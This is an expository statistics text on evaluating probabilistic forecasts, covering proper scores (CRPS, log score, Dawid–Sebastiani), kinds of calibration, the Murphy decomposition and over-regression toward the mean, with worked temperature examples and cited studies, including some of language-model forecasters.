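A small number of enormous overestimates is a more likely cause of the poor CRPS on measles than the one Merrill and colleagues give, which is the routine seasons when cases stayed well below the models' high percentiles. Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at the 20-week horizon. In a separate test on Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 gave medians about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome. The paper's own calibration figures also fit the routine-season explanation poorly. Sixteen weeks ahead, only 21 percent of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, on average across the models, when 90 percent should have. The upper percentiles were usually too low, and the more capable models came closer to 90 percent.

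Whether the more capable models are worse forecasters therefore depends on how much extremely large errors matter to the person using the forecast. They matter a great deal to someone stockpiling medicine in proportion to the forecast. If the person only needs to know whether cases will exceed a hospital's capacity, the relevant measure is the Brier score at that threshold.

Merrill and colleagues recommend that evaluations include a score that covers the tails, either the CRPS or the log score. The choice between them could still lead to different conclusions, because the log score responds much less to the size of an overestimate. Suppose the bold forecaster spreads the 10 percent evenly from 100 cases up to a maximum. Raising that maximum from 10,000 to 100,000 nearly quadruples the expected CRPS, from 106 to 405, but increases the average log score by only 0.23 nats.

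## Calibration and sharpness: what each measure can detect

An average score can show that one forecaster did better than another, but not why. The worse forecaster may have been biased or overconfident, or may have lacked information the other had. To separate these faults, statisticians check calibration, but there are several kinds, and a very poor forecaster can pass the weaker checks.

### Matching the averages

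The weakest requirement is that the average outcome equals the average forecast mean and the average squared error equals the average predicted variance. In the running example, where Y = 0.8X + 0.6E, the forecaster who read the signal X backward meets this requirement with a mean of −0.8X and a variance of 2.92. On a temperature scale with an average of 70 degrees and a standard deviation of 10, this forecaster reports "58, give or take 17" when the best forecast is "82, give or take 6".

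Marginal calibration is a requirement on the whole distribution of outcomes. For every threshold y, the average probability that the forecasts gave to an outcome of at most y must equal the share of outcomes that were at most y:

E F(y) = G(y),

where G is the base-rate distribution. The backward forecaster fails this check. Their forecasts give an average chance of 14 percent to a high above 90 degrees, but only 2 percent of days are that hot.

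The backward forecaster can pass the test of marginal calibration by cutting its standard deviation from 17 degrees to 6. Its means vary exactly as much as the correct ones, so its forecasts now average out to the base-rate distribution. However, only 51 percent of outcomes fall inside its 95 percent intervals, and its average squared error is eight times the predicted variance. Gneiting and colleagues use such a "sign-biased" forecaster to show how little marginal calibration guarantees.

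Conformal prediction, a method for building prediction intervals, guarantees "marginal coverage", which is different from marginal calibration. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that conformal prediction researchers also call this guarantee "calibration", although it has no direct link to the kinds described here.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, F(y). If the forecast is "70, give or take 4" and the high is 77, the PIT value is 0.96, because the forecast probability of a high of 77 or less was 96 percent. A forecaster is PIT-calibrated if these values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A tenth of the outcomes then fall below the forecasts' 10th percentiles, half fall below the medians, and central intervals of every size contain their stated share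 of outcomes.

Analysts usually draw a histogram of the PIT values, which should be flat. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, forecasts that are too narrow produce a U shape, and biased forecasts produce a slope. For normal outcomes, doubling the forecast's standard deviation from its correct value puts 82 percent of the PIT values in the middle half of the histogram, and halving it puts only 26 percent there. *Forecasting* (2020) notes that weather services draw the same kind of histogram for sets of model runs, using the rank of each outcome among the runs. It adds that the number of bars needs to be chosen carefully when the test set is small.

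The backward forecaster passes this test with the wide forecasts and fails it with the narrow ones, the reverse of the results for marginal calibration. Their error is 1.6X + 0.6E, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.92. Reporting that variance makes the PIT values uniform, while reporting 0.36 puts far too many of them near 0 and 1. PIT calibration and marginal calibration therefore do not imply each other.

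Errors in different forecasts can also cancel in the PIT histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulate an example that Hamill published in 2001, in which a chief forecaster hands each forecast to one of three students at random. The true standard deviation is 1. One student's mean is always 0.5 too high, another's is always 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but reports a variance of 1.69. The biased students produce too many PIT values near the ends, and the third produces too many in the middle. When the three students' forecasts are pooled, the share of PIT values below any level p differs from p by at most 0.0032, so the histogram looks flat even though every forecast is wrong. The average log score is 1.52, compared with 1.41 for a forecaster who always issues the correct distribution.

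### Auto-calibration

A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, among all the cases that received the same forecast, the outcomes have the forecast distribution. For example, it should rain on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast of rain. The backward forecaster is not auto-calibrated, no matter what variance they report, because the high averages 82 degrees on the days when they predict 58.

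Auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. If outcomes follow the forecast distribution within each group of identical forecasts, the PIT values are uniform within each group and so uniform overall. The average of all the forecast distributions also equals the overall distribution of outcomes, because the two match within each group.

The converse is false, as Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, proved with an example that has only three possible outcomes. The forecaster issues three forecasts equally often:

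| Forecast for low, middle, high | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Each column averages to one third for every outcome, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated. The PIT values are also uniform, once we spread each outcome's value evenly over the range of cumulative probability that the forecast gave it. But none of the three forecasts matches the frequencies beside it, and replacing each forecast with those frequencies would improve the average log score by 0.13 nats. With only two possible outcomes, PIT calibration is equivalent to auto-calibration, so uniform PIT values would guarantee that each forecast matched its frequencies.

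Forecasts of a continuous quantity rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators group them by some feature, such as the mean. Gneiting and Resin point out that grouping by the variance can mislead evaluators. In the running example, the best forecast always has a variance of 0.36, so all its cases land in one group, where the outcomes have a variance of 1. An evaluator who compared these two variances would wrongly fault the best forecast. The correct comparison is between the forecast variance and the average squared error around each forecast's own mean.

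### Calibration relative to information

The base-rate forecast is auto-calibrated because it gives the same distribution every time and the outcomes follow that distribution. To fault it, we need a stronger requirement. A forecast is ideal relative to a body of information if it is the distribution of the outcome given that information. The base-rate forecast is ideal for someone who knows nothing about the day, but not for someone who knows X. The best forecast is ideal relative to X, but not relative to X and E together.

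The person checking a forecast (the examiner) often has different information from the forecaster. A central bank, for example, may use internal data that outsiders cannot see. Tsyplakov (2014), in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner*, argues that the examiner should combine their own information with what the forecast reveals. The forecast should match the distribution of outcomes given both sources of information.

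Sorting the cases by X can miss a fault, as a variant of one of Tsyplakov's examples shows. Suppose a forecaster in the running example knows 0.8X but adds random noise with a variance of 0.64 before reporting it as the mean. The errors then have a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the forecaster correctly reports this. At every value of X, the forecasts are right on average, the squared errors match the predicted variance and the PIT values are uniform. The fault appears only when we sort by the forecast mean. When that mean is 2, the average outcome is 1, because half of the variation in the forecasts is noise. Despite knowing X, this forecaster has an expected log score of 1.419, no better than the base-rate forecast.

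For forecasts made one step at a time, economists often check that the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. Tsyplakov shows that passing both checks guarantees an ideal forecast only when the forecaster uses no information other than the series' own past. If the days in the running example are independent of one another, the base-rate forecaster, the noisy forecaster and the backward forecaster with the wide intervals all pass both checks.

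### Maximizing sharpness subject to calibration

As the base-rate forecast shows, none of these checks rewards a forecaster for being informative. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025), which selects models by how uniform their PIT values are, therefore suggests also using a proper score. Gneiting and colleagues propose maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. They conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one, but left open which kind of calibration the principle needs. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) traces the term "sharpness" to Bross and Bross.

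Marginal calibration is too weak to identify good forecasts, even when combined with sharpness. A forecaster who picks a high temperature at random from the historical record each morning and predicts it with certainty is marginally calibrated and as sharp as possible, but the forecasts contain no information about that day's weather.

PIT calibration is also too weak, as an example from Gneiting and colleagues shows. Suppose the true standard deviation is 5 degrees on changeable days and 1 degree on calm days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The forecaster issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions each day, with standard deviations of 5 and 2 on changeable days and 2.5 and 1 on calm days. All the forecasts have the correct mean, but they are too narrow on changeable days and too wide on calm days. The effects on the PIT values cancel exactly, so the forecaster is PIT-calibrated.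 The average predicted variance is 9.1, compared with a true average of 13, so the forecaster is also sharper than the ideal forecaster, even though their forecasts are worse.

With auto-calibration, the principle holds. Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, gives a short proof. Take all the cases in which an auto-calibrated forecaster issued the distribution F. The outcomes follow F, so their average score is S(F, F), which depends only on the forecast. Averaging over all the forecasts gives

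E S(F, Y) = E S(F, F).

S(F, F) is the entropy of F under the log score and the variance of F under the squared error of the mean. Both measure how spread out the forecast is, so among auto-calibrated forecasters the one with the better expected score is always the sharper one. The ideal forecast is auto-calibrated and has the best expected score that its information allows, so it is the sharpest auto-calibrated forecast that anyone could make from that information. A forecaster with more information can be at least as sharp.

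The proof has a practical limit, which Tsyplakov acknowledges. Few real forecasters are perfectly auto-calibrated, and for the others sharpness can be deceptive.

### Splitting a score into three parts

A proper score can compare forecasters who are not calibrated because it combines calibration and information in one number. Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two for the Brier score in 1973, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extended the result to every proper score.

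Let H be the distribution of outcomes among all the cases that received the forecast F, and G the base-rate distribution. In the cases with forecast F, the expected score is the score that H would receive plus the divergence of F from H:

S(F, H) = S(H, H) + d(F, H).

If someone had issued the base-rate forecast in the same cases, their expected score would have been S(H, H) + d(G, H). Averaged over all cases, that is the base-rate forecast's overall score, S(G, G), so the average of S(H, H) is S(G, G) − E d(G, H). Substituting this gives

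E S(F, Y) = S(G, G) − E d(G, H) + E d(F, H).

The three terms are uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast and is the same for every forecaster. Resolution measures how much the distribution of outcomes changes from one forecast to another, which is the information the forecasts contain. Miscalibration is how much worse the forecaster scores than if they had reported H, and is zero for an auto-calibrated forecaster.

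For the log score, uncertainty is the entropy of the base-rate distribution, and the other two terms are average Kullback–Leibler divergences. For the squared error of the mean, let m be the average outcome among all cases with forecast mean μ. Then

E(Y − μ)² = Var(Y) − Var(m) + E(μ − m)².

The best forecast in the running example has a log score of 1.419 − 0.511 + 0 = 0.908 and a squared error of 1 − 0.64 + 0 = 0.36. The noisy forecaster has a resolution of 0.193 and a miscalibration of 0.193, which cancel out, so their log score matches the base-rate forecast's. They have useful information but lose all its benefit by treating the noise as signal.

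Squared error does not account for mistakes in the forecast spread or information about it. Suppose the mean is always 0 and the variance is 1 on half the days and 9 on the rest. A forecaster who knows which kind of day is coming has zero resolution under squared error, but about 0.19 nats under the log score.

Pohle illustrates the split with an outcome that is the sum of a signal and an unpredictable error, both standard normal. The informed forecaster knows the signal and reports it as the mean, with a variance of 1. The sign-reversed forecaster reports minus the signal, also with a variance of 1. The noisy forecaster observes the signal with an added error but reports it as if it were exact. With a noise variance of 0.5, the results are:

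| Forecaster | Squared error | Resolution | Miscalibration | Log score | Resolution | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Sign-reversed | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Noisy | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Noisy, recalibrated | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.56 | 0.20 | 0 |

The sign-reversed forecaster has as much resolution as the informed one. Someone who knew about the mistake could flip the sign and have a perfect forecast, but anyone who trusted the forecasts would do much better with the base rate. Recalibrating the noisy forecaster multiplies its signal by two thirds and raises the variance to 1.33. This moves the forecasts toward the average, which improves them here, though a forecaster can also move them too far.

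Using noisy information can improve a forecaster's squared error while worsening its log score. With a noise variance of 0.8, the noisy forecaster has a lower squared error than the base rate (1.80 compared with 2.00) but a higher log score (1.82 compared with 1.77). Its means are more accurate than the base rate's, but it reports a variance of 1 when its errors have a variance of 1.8. Reporting 1.8 instead would lower its log score to 1.71.

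To estimate the split from data, we need the distribution of outcomes given each forecast. For forecasts of a mean, Pohle estimates it by regressing outcomes on forecasts. The method showed no sign of miscalibration in inflation and growth forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate than those for the current quarter because they had less resolution. Gneiting and Resin made a similar comparison for butterfly populations. A model that ignored all the explanatory variables and a regression that used them were both reliable, but the regression had much more resolution. For forecasts of whole distributions, the same estimate is usually impractical because two forecasts can differ in too many ways. The three parts of the log score are therefore usually hard to compute, even though the score itself is easy to compute.

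### Six forecasters of one series

Tsyplakov's 2013 paper compares the checks on a simulation from Mitchell and Wallis. Each value in a series is 0.15 times the previous value, plus 0.2 times the value before that, plus standard normal noise. The ideal forecaster uses both past values and the base-rate forecaster uses neither. The "last value" and "value before last" forecasters each correctly use only the value they are named after, and the combined forecaster issues an equal mixture of their two forecasts. The unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of the ideal forecast and a copy of that forecast shifted up or down by 1 at random.

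Tsyplakov ran 5,000 simulations with 150 outcomes each, and also tried series of 1,500. The last column gives the share of runs in which a test, described below, rejected the forecaster at the 5 percent level:

| Forecaster | Expected log score | Best of six, 150 outcomes | Best of six, 1,500 outcomes | Rejected by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.418 | 66.5% | 98.6% | 4.5% |
| Combined | 1.425 | 13.2% | 1.3% | 17.4% |
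| Value before last | 1.430 | 12.2% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| Last value | 1.438 | 6.8% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Base rate | 1.456 | 1.2% | 0.0% | – |
| Unfocused | 1.529 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

The unfocused forecaster has the worst log score but passes the PIT test perfectly. To see why, measure everything from the ideal forecast's mean, and let a be the point at which the forecast shifted upward has a cumulative probability of p:

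½[Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)] = p,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The forecast shifted downward has the same shape, moved down by 1, so it reaches p at a − 1. The PIT value is at most p if the outcome is below a on upward days or below a − 1 on downward days. The two kinds of day are equally common, so the chance of this is ½[Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)], which is p. The PIT values are also independent over time, so testing for that doesn't help.

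The test that detects the unfocused forecaster converts each PIT value into z, the point on the standard normal distribution with that cumulative probability. For a normal forecast, z is the outcome minus the forecast mean, divided by the forecast standard deviation. If the forecaster is auto-calibrated, z averages zero for every forecast, so the product of z and the forecast mean must also average zero. The unfocused forecaster's z tends to be negative when its mean is too high and positive when its mean is too low, so the product averages less than zero. The test rejected this forecaster in 99.8 percent of runs.

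This test cannot detect lost information. It rejected the two forecasters who used only one past value about as often as it rejected the ideal forecaster, because all three are auto-calibrated. Tsyplakov did not apply it to the base-rate forecaster, whose mean never changes. The combined forecaster fails the PIT test and is not auto-calibrated, but it has a better log score than either of the two auto-calibrated forecasters it combines, because its additional information improves the score more than its miscalibration worsens it.

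The log score ranks all six forecasters correctly in the long run, but with 150 outcomes the ideal forecaster came first in only about two thirds of runs. The past explains about 7 percent of the variance in this series, so even the base-rate forecast's expected score is only 0.038 worse than the ideal forecaster's. An ordinary test of the score difference detected this gap in 45.7 percent of runs.

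Tsyplakov improved on this by using the score difference that every probabilistic forecast implies between itself and a rival. If the base-rate forecast were right, the ideal forecaster would score worse than it by about 0.041 on average. The ideal forecaster actually scores better by 0.038, so the gap between the implied and actual differences is about twice the actual difference. A test of this gap rejected the base-rate forecast in 92.6 percent of runs, but the test still needs a better-informed rival.

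Scores can also reveal miscalibration that other tests miss. In one simulation in Tsyplakov's 2014 paper, the outcome depended on a known signal and on noise whose variance changed from case to case. One forecaster combined two partly informed forecasts and corrected the result for its average spread and its dependence on the signal. Tests of the mean and spread on 200 outcomes rejected this forecaster in only 4 to 6 percent of runs, about as often as they would reject a perfect one. Another test compared each log score with the forecast's entropy and checked whether the difference depended on that entropy. It rejected the forecaster in 62 percent of runs.

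A forecast's spread can be right on average but wrong on particular days. The same paper shows this with forecasts of daily returns on Russia's RTS stock index from 1995 to 2013. A method that fitted a distribution to the last 200 returns had the right average spread, but its spread was wrong at identifiable times because it adjusted too slowly when the market became calm or turbulent. A model that tracked volatility from day to day made its forecasts somewhat too wide and failed the test of average spread, but it had the better log score, 2.148 compared with 2.217 (lower is better).

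No finite set of tests can establish auto-calibration, because there is always another feature of the forecasts to sort by. Tsyplakov advises examiners to test a forecast using the best rival forecast they can build.

### Which measures detect which faults

The table covers each fault on its own, over a long record of forecasts. "Wrong spread by case" means the average variance is right but the forecaster assigned the variances to the wrong cases. "Wrong shape" means the mean and variance are right but the shape of the distribution is wrong. "Lost information" means the forecaster ignored some evidence but reported the correct distribution given the rest. For the squared error and the three scores at the bottom, "yes" means a forecaster with the fault has a worse expected score than one without it.

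| Measure | Bias | Wrong average spread | Wrong spread by case | Wrong shape | Lost information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the mean | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Squared error of the mean | Yes | No | No | No | If it concerns the mean |
| Spread–error ratio | Yes, but it looks like too little spread | Yes | No | No | No |
| Marginal calibration | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | Usually | No |
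| PIT histogram | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | No |
| Auto-calibration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | If it concerns the mean or variance |
| CRPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weakly | Yes |
| Log score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

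## Regression toward the mean: when it is right and where it hides

In the running example, the best forecast is always closer to the average than the signal behind it. When the weather model's output X is 1.5 standard deviations above average, a forecaster who copied the signal would predict a high of 85 degrees, but the best forecast has a mean of 82. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. Every good forecaster regresses, but it is possible to regress too far, and many common checks don't detect that mistake.

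Francis Galton first noticed the effect in the sizes of seeds. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he reported it for human height, using data on 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The children's heights differed from the population average by about two thirds as much as their mid-parent heights did. If a mid-parent height was 3 inches above average, the children were typically about 2 inches above average.

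Galton attributed this to remote ancestors, whose heights average out to those of the whole population and so dilute the parents' influence. But the same data showed regression in the other direction. A man 3 inches taller than average typically had a mid-parent only 1 inch above average, which dilution can't explain. Galton's explanation was that couples of ordinary height are so common that a very tall man is more often their exceptional son than the typical son of very tall parents. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, stresses that the effect is statistical, not genetic.

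Senn illustrates regression toward the mean by simulating the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions, with a correlation of just under 0.8 between the readings. Nobody received treatment, and the population did not change overall. Yet among the 285 people whose first reading was high, the average reading fell by more than 2 points.

### Why forecast means should vary less than outcomes

Lane attributes the effect to skill and luck in *Regression Toward the Mean*. People with top scores on a test tend to be both able and lucky, and only the ability carries over to the next test. If we measure both scores in standard deviations from their averages, the best straight-line prediction of the second score is the first multiplied by the correlation r. In Lane's example, the correlation between math and verbal SAT scores is 0.835, so a student who scored 1.6 standard deviations above average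 in math has a predicted verbal score 1.34 standard deviations above average. In the running example r is 0.8, so the best mean is 0.8X.

The law of total variance gives the general rule. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the outcome given everything the forecaster knows. Then

Var(Y) = Var(m) + E(v).

The error Y − m averages zero whatever information the forecaster has, so it is uncorrelated with m, and the variance of Y is the variance of m plus the variance of the error. The best forecast means therefore have a smaller variance than the outcomes, and the difference is the average variance that remains given the forecaster's information. In the running example, the outcome variance of 1 is the sum of 0.64 for the best forecast means and 0.36 for the errors. On the temperature scale, the highs have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the best forecast means have one of 8.

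Forecast means should vary less than the outcomes, because the rest of the variation belongs in the forecast variances. A forecaster who sees this gap in past data would be wrong to stretch the means until they vary as much as the outcomes.

### People who regress too little

Much of the psychological evidence concerns people who regress too little. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, asked three groups to predict the grade averages of ten hypothetical students, each from a single percentile score. They told the first group, who only had to convert the score to another scale, that it was the student's percentile for grades. They told the second group that it came from a test of mental concentration on which the same person could score quite differently from day to day, and the third that it came from a test of sense of humor that could not predict grades with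 high accuracy.

The second group's predictions should have varied much less than the first group's, but the standard deviations were 0.87 and 0.91 grade points. The third group's predictions had a standard deviation of 0.69, which still implied a correlation of about 0.70 between humor and grades.

Kahneman and Tversky found the same pattern among Israeli army officers, who assessed candidates for several days and then predicted their final grades in officer school. In more than 200 cases, the predictions had almost the same distribution as the actual grades, except that the officers predicted too few failures. The officers knew of research showing that their predictions correlated with the results at only about 0.2 to 0.4.

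If predictions and outcomes have the same mean and variance and a correlation of r, the average squared error is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the outcomes. For correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, that is 1.2 to 1.6 times the variance. Predicting the average grade for every candidate would give an error equal to the variance, so the officers' predictions did worse by this measure even though they contained real information. Multiplying each prediction's distance from the average by r would have reduced the error to 1 − r² times the variance, or between 0.84 and 0.96 times the variance.

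This evidence has limits. Kahneman and Tversky note that people also tend to avoid extreme answers on any scale, which pulls their predictions toward the average, so the experiments compared judgments equally subject to this habit. The participants also made few predictions and received no feedback. In *Regression to the Mean*, which reports four later experiments, Hogarth and Soyer (2021) still describe a lack of systematic evidence on how, when and why people fail to recognize regression. The usual remedy is to pull predictions toward the average, but a forecaster can pull them too far.

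### Over-regressed forecasts and the calibration slope

A forecast is over-regressed if its mean or variance lies closer to the overall average than the forecaster's information justifies. For a forecaster who knows X, the base-rate forecast is as over-regressed as possible.

*Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the lowest expected squared error that any forecaster can achieve from a given set of features. The paper's models predict the efficiency of Google's computing clusters. The method is to group the test cases with identical features, calculate the variance of the outcomes in each group, and average these variances. With no features, all the cases form one group and the limit is the variance of the whole population. In the running example, the limit is 0.36 with X and 1 without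 it. The method needs repeated cases, because a group with only one case has a variance of zero.

The calibration slope is a more practical check. An analyst fits a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecast means, and its slope is

b = Cov(Y, μ)/Var(μ).

If the slope is 1 and the intercept is zero, users can take the forecast means at face value. A slope of 2 means that outcomes typically lie twice as far from the average as the forecasts do, so the forecasts are over-regressed. The army officers' slope would have been about 0.2 to 0.4, because the slope equals the correlation when predictions vary as much as outcomes. Economists call the method Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, after a 1969 paper by Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz.

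The slope can distinguish over-regression from a lack of information, but the variance of the forecast means cannot. Suppose two forecasters in the running example both issue means with a variance of 0.16. The first has only a weak signal, whose correlation with the outcome is 0.4, and uses it correctly, which gives a slope of 1 and an average squared error of 0.84. The second knows X but reports a mean of 0.4X, which gives a slope of 2 and an average squared error of 0.52. The second forecaster is more accurate, but could do much better with the same information.

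*Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) tested whether the intercept was 0 and the slope 1 in a large collection of US survey forecasts made since 1968. Inflation forecasts did very badly on this joint test, while forecasts of several other variables generally did much better. A forecast can fail the test without over-regression. For example, a forecast that is always one percentage point too low has a slope of exactly 1 and fails because of its intercept. The forecasters in these surveys did tend to underestimate inflation.

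Recent forecasts by language models err slightly in the other direction: they are too extreme. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to predict the results, which appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The slopes were all below 1, at 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra. These slopes are uncertain because the 862 results come from only 21 papers.

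A straight line can also miss faults that affect only part of the range. Gneiting and Resin instead fit the best nondecreasing curve to the outcomes as a function of the forecast means. The curve follows the diagonal if the forecasts are well calibrated and is steeper if they are over-regressed. A bend in the curve shows which forecasts need correcting.

### Halving the best means

The forecaster who reports 0.4X instead of 0.8X can pass a surprising number of checks. The error is

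Y − 0.4X = 0.4X + 0.6E,

which is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Suppose the forecaster honestly reports this variance. When X is 1.5, the forecast is "76, give or take 7.2", although the best forecast is "82, give or take 6".

The forecaster has no bias overall, and the average predicted variance matches the average squared error. The PIT values are also exactly uniform, because the error divided by its reported standard deviation follows a standard normal distribution. But 84 percent of highs fall in the upper half of the forecast distribution when X is 1.5, and 84 percent fall in the lower half when X is −1.5. These errors cancel in the pooled histogram.

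The table compares this forecaster with the best forecast and the base-rate forecast:

| Measure | Best forecast | Halved means | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average predicted variance | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Average squared error | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| PIT values | Uniform | Uniform | Uniform |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 2 | Undefined |
| Variance of means plus average predicted variance | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
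| Dawid–Sebastiani score | −0.02 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Log score | 0.908 | 1.092 | 1.419 |

Halving the means worsens the log score by ½ ln(0.52/0.36), or 0.18 nats. The error matters much more to someone who cares about extremes. When X is 2, the true chance of a high above 90 degrees is 25 percent, but the over-regressed forecast puts it at 5 percent.

The base-rate forecast loses 0.51 nats but passes every calibration check. The calibration slope can't detect the loss, because fitting a slope requires forecast means that vary. An evaluator who relied on calibration alone would therefore approve the base-rate forecast, which uses none of the signal, while faulting the forecaster who used half of it.

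Mild over-regression is also hard to detect because it raises the average squared error only slightly. If a forecaster multiplies the best means by k, the average squared error is 0.36 + 0.64(1 − k)². Halving the means keeps three quarters of the improvement over the base-rate forecast, and shrinking them by 10 percent keeps 99 percent of it. Exaggerating the means by half gives the same average squared error as halving them. A forecaster who is unsure how far to regress therefore doesn't need to find the exact amount.

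One might object that calibration checks would do better on real data. Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation to show the weakness of PIT checks, and Wallis argues in *Evaluating density forecasts* that it has some unrealistic features.

The assumption that cases are independent matters here, because real weather comes in warm and cold spells. Suppose the signal X has a correlation of 0.7 from one day to the next, while the noise E is new every day. The best forecast's errors are then uncorrelated over time. The day-to-day correlation is 0.22 for the errors of the forecaster with halved means and 0.45 for those of the base-rate forecast. An evaluator could detect both faults without a rival forecast by looking for runs of errors in the same direction. This doesn't work for cases with no natural order, such as the studies that Vivalt used.

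### Variances drawn toward their average

A forecaster can also regress the variances. Suppose the outcome always has a mean of 0, but its variance is 0.25 on half the days and 1.75 on the rest. On the temperature scale, the standard deviation is 5 degrees on steady days and about 13 on unsettled ones. The forecaster can tell the two kinds of day apart but still issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 every day.

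The squared error of the mean averages 1 for both the constant forecaster and the one who reports the correct variances. Both also predict a variance of 1 on average, so their spread–error ratios are exactly right. However, the constant forecast's log score is 1.419, compared with 1.212 for the correct one, a loss of 0.21 nats. The constant forecast loses 0.32 nats on steady days, when it is too vague, and 0.10 on unsettled days, when it is overconfident.

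The Dawid–Sebastiani score also detects the fault, at 1.00 compared with 0.59, just as it detects variances assigned to the wrong days.

The PIT histogram also shows a warning sign, but the forecaster can easily remove it. The pooled outcomes are more concentrated near zero than a normal distribution with the same variance, so 61 percent of the PIT values fall in the middle half of the histogram. If the forecaster instead issues the true base-rate distribution, an equal mixture of the two normal distributions, the PIT values become uniform. The forecast is then auto-calibrated, but it still loses 0.16 nats because it doesn't distinguish steady days from unsettled ones.

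If the forecaster regresses the variances only halfway, to 0.625 and 1.375, the loss falls to 0.09 nats. An evaluator can now find the fault by sorting the days by predicted variance. From the low-variance group to the high-variance group, the average squared error rises by 1.5, while the predicted variance rises by only 0.75. The ratio of these increases, 2, works like a calibration slope for the variances.

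Vivalt made a similar comparison for the forecasts of study results. For five of the six models, the 80 percent intervals contained between 75 and 83 percent of the results. Intervals of a single, well-chosen width would also have achieved this coverage. Vivalt therefore also sorted the forecasts into five groups by interval width. Wider intervals generally came with larger errors, so the widths gave some indication of which results were harder to predict.

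### Testing the claim about means and variances

A forecast that regresses too far toward the mean can still have the right mean on average, and its reported variance can match its errors. If both are true, an evaluation based only on means and variances will miss the fault, but the log score will show it.

The first premise is true if the forecaster regresses toward the right average, but people don't always do this. Kahneman and Tversky told one group of participants that personality descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One description was designed to give no information about which profession the man belonged to. The median answer in both groups was a 50 percent chance that he was an engineer, when it should have been about 30 percent in the first group and 70 percent in the second. These participants regressed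 toward an even split instead of the base rate. Over many such cases, comparing the average forecast with the average outcome would reveal the bias.

The second premise is true, since any forecaster with a record of past errors can match the reported variance to them. But this leaves a trace that an evaluator can find using only means and variances. Split each outcome into the forecast mean and the error. If the forecaster is unbiased and the predicted variance matches the squared errors on average, then

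Var(μ) + E(σ²) = Var(Y) − 2(b − 1)Var(μ),

where b is the calibration slope. The law of total variance requires the left side to equal the variance of the outcomes, which is 1 in the running example. With halved means it is 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.68. The forecasts as a whole are therefore less spread out than the weather. On average, they give highs above 90 degrees a chance of 0.8 percent, but such highs occur on 2.3 percent of days.

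The forecaster could correct the total by reporting a variance of 0.84 instead of 0.52. But the predicted variance would then be much larger than the squared errors, and the spread–error ratio would rise to 1.27. With halved means, no reported variance passes both checks. Mixing the best forecast half and half with the base-rate forecast also gives a total of 1 and a ratio of 1.27. The base-rate forecast passes both checks because its means have no variance and the last term in the equation is zero.

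The conclusion that moment-based evaluations find nothing wrong is therefore too broad. It holds for pooled checks, but even the squared error of the mean, the simplest moment measure, ranks the three forecasters in the table correctly. The squared error fails on the regressed variances, but the Dawid–Sebastiani score detects those too.

Pooling data can hide errors in the means even when the calibration slope is checked. Suppose a forecaster halves the best forecast's means in winter, exaggerates them by 21 percent in summer, and correctly reports the resulting error variance in each season. The slope is 2 in winter and 0.83 in summer, but exactly 1 over the whole year. The forecasts also have no bias, uniform PIT values, a spread–error ratio of 1 and the correct total variance. Yet their average squared error is 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the best forecast, and their log score is 0.11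 nats worse. Calculating the slope separately for each season would reveal both faults.

The last premise, that the log score will reveal the fault, holds only if the evaluator has something to compare the score with. Roulston and Smith's check, which compares the average log score with the average entropy of the forecasts, would not detect the halved means, because both averages are 1.092.

### A log score without a baseline

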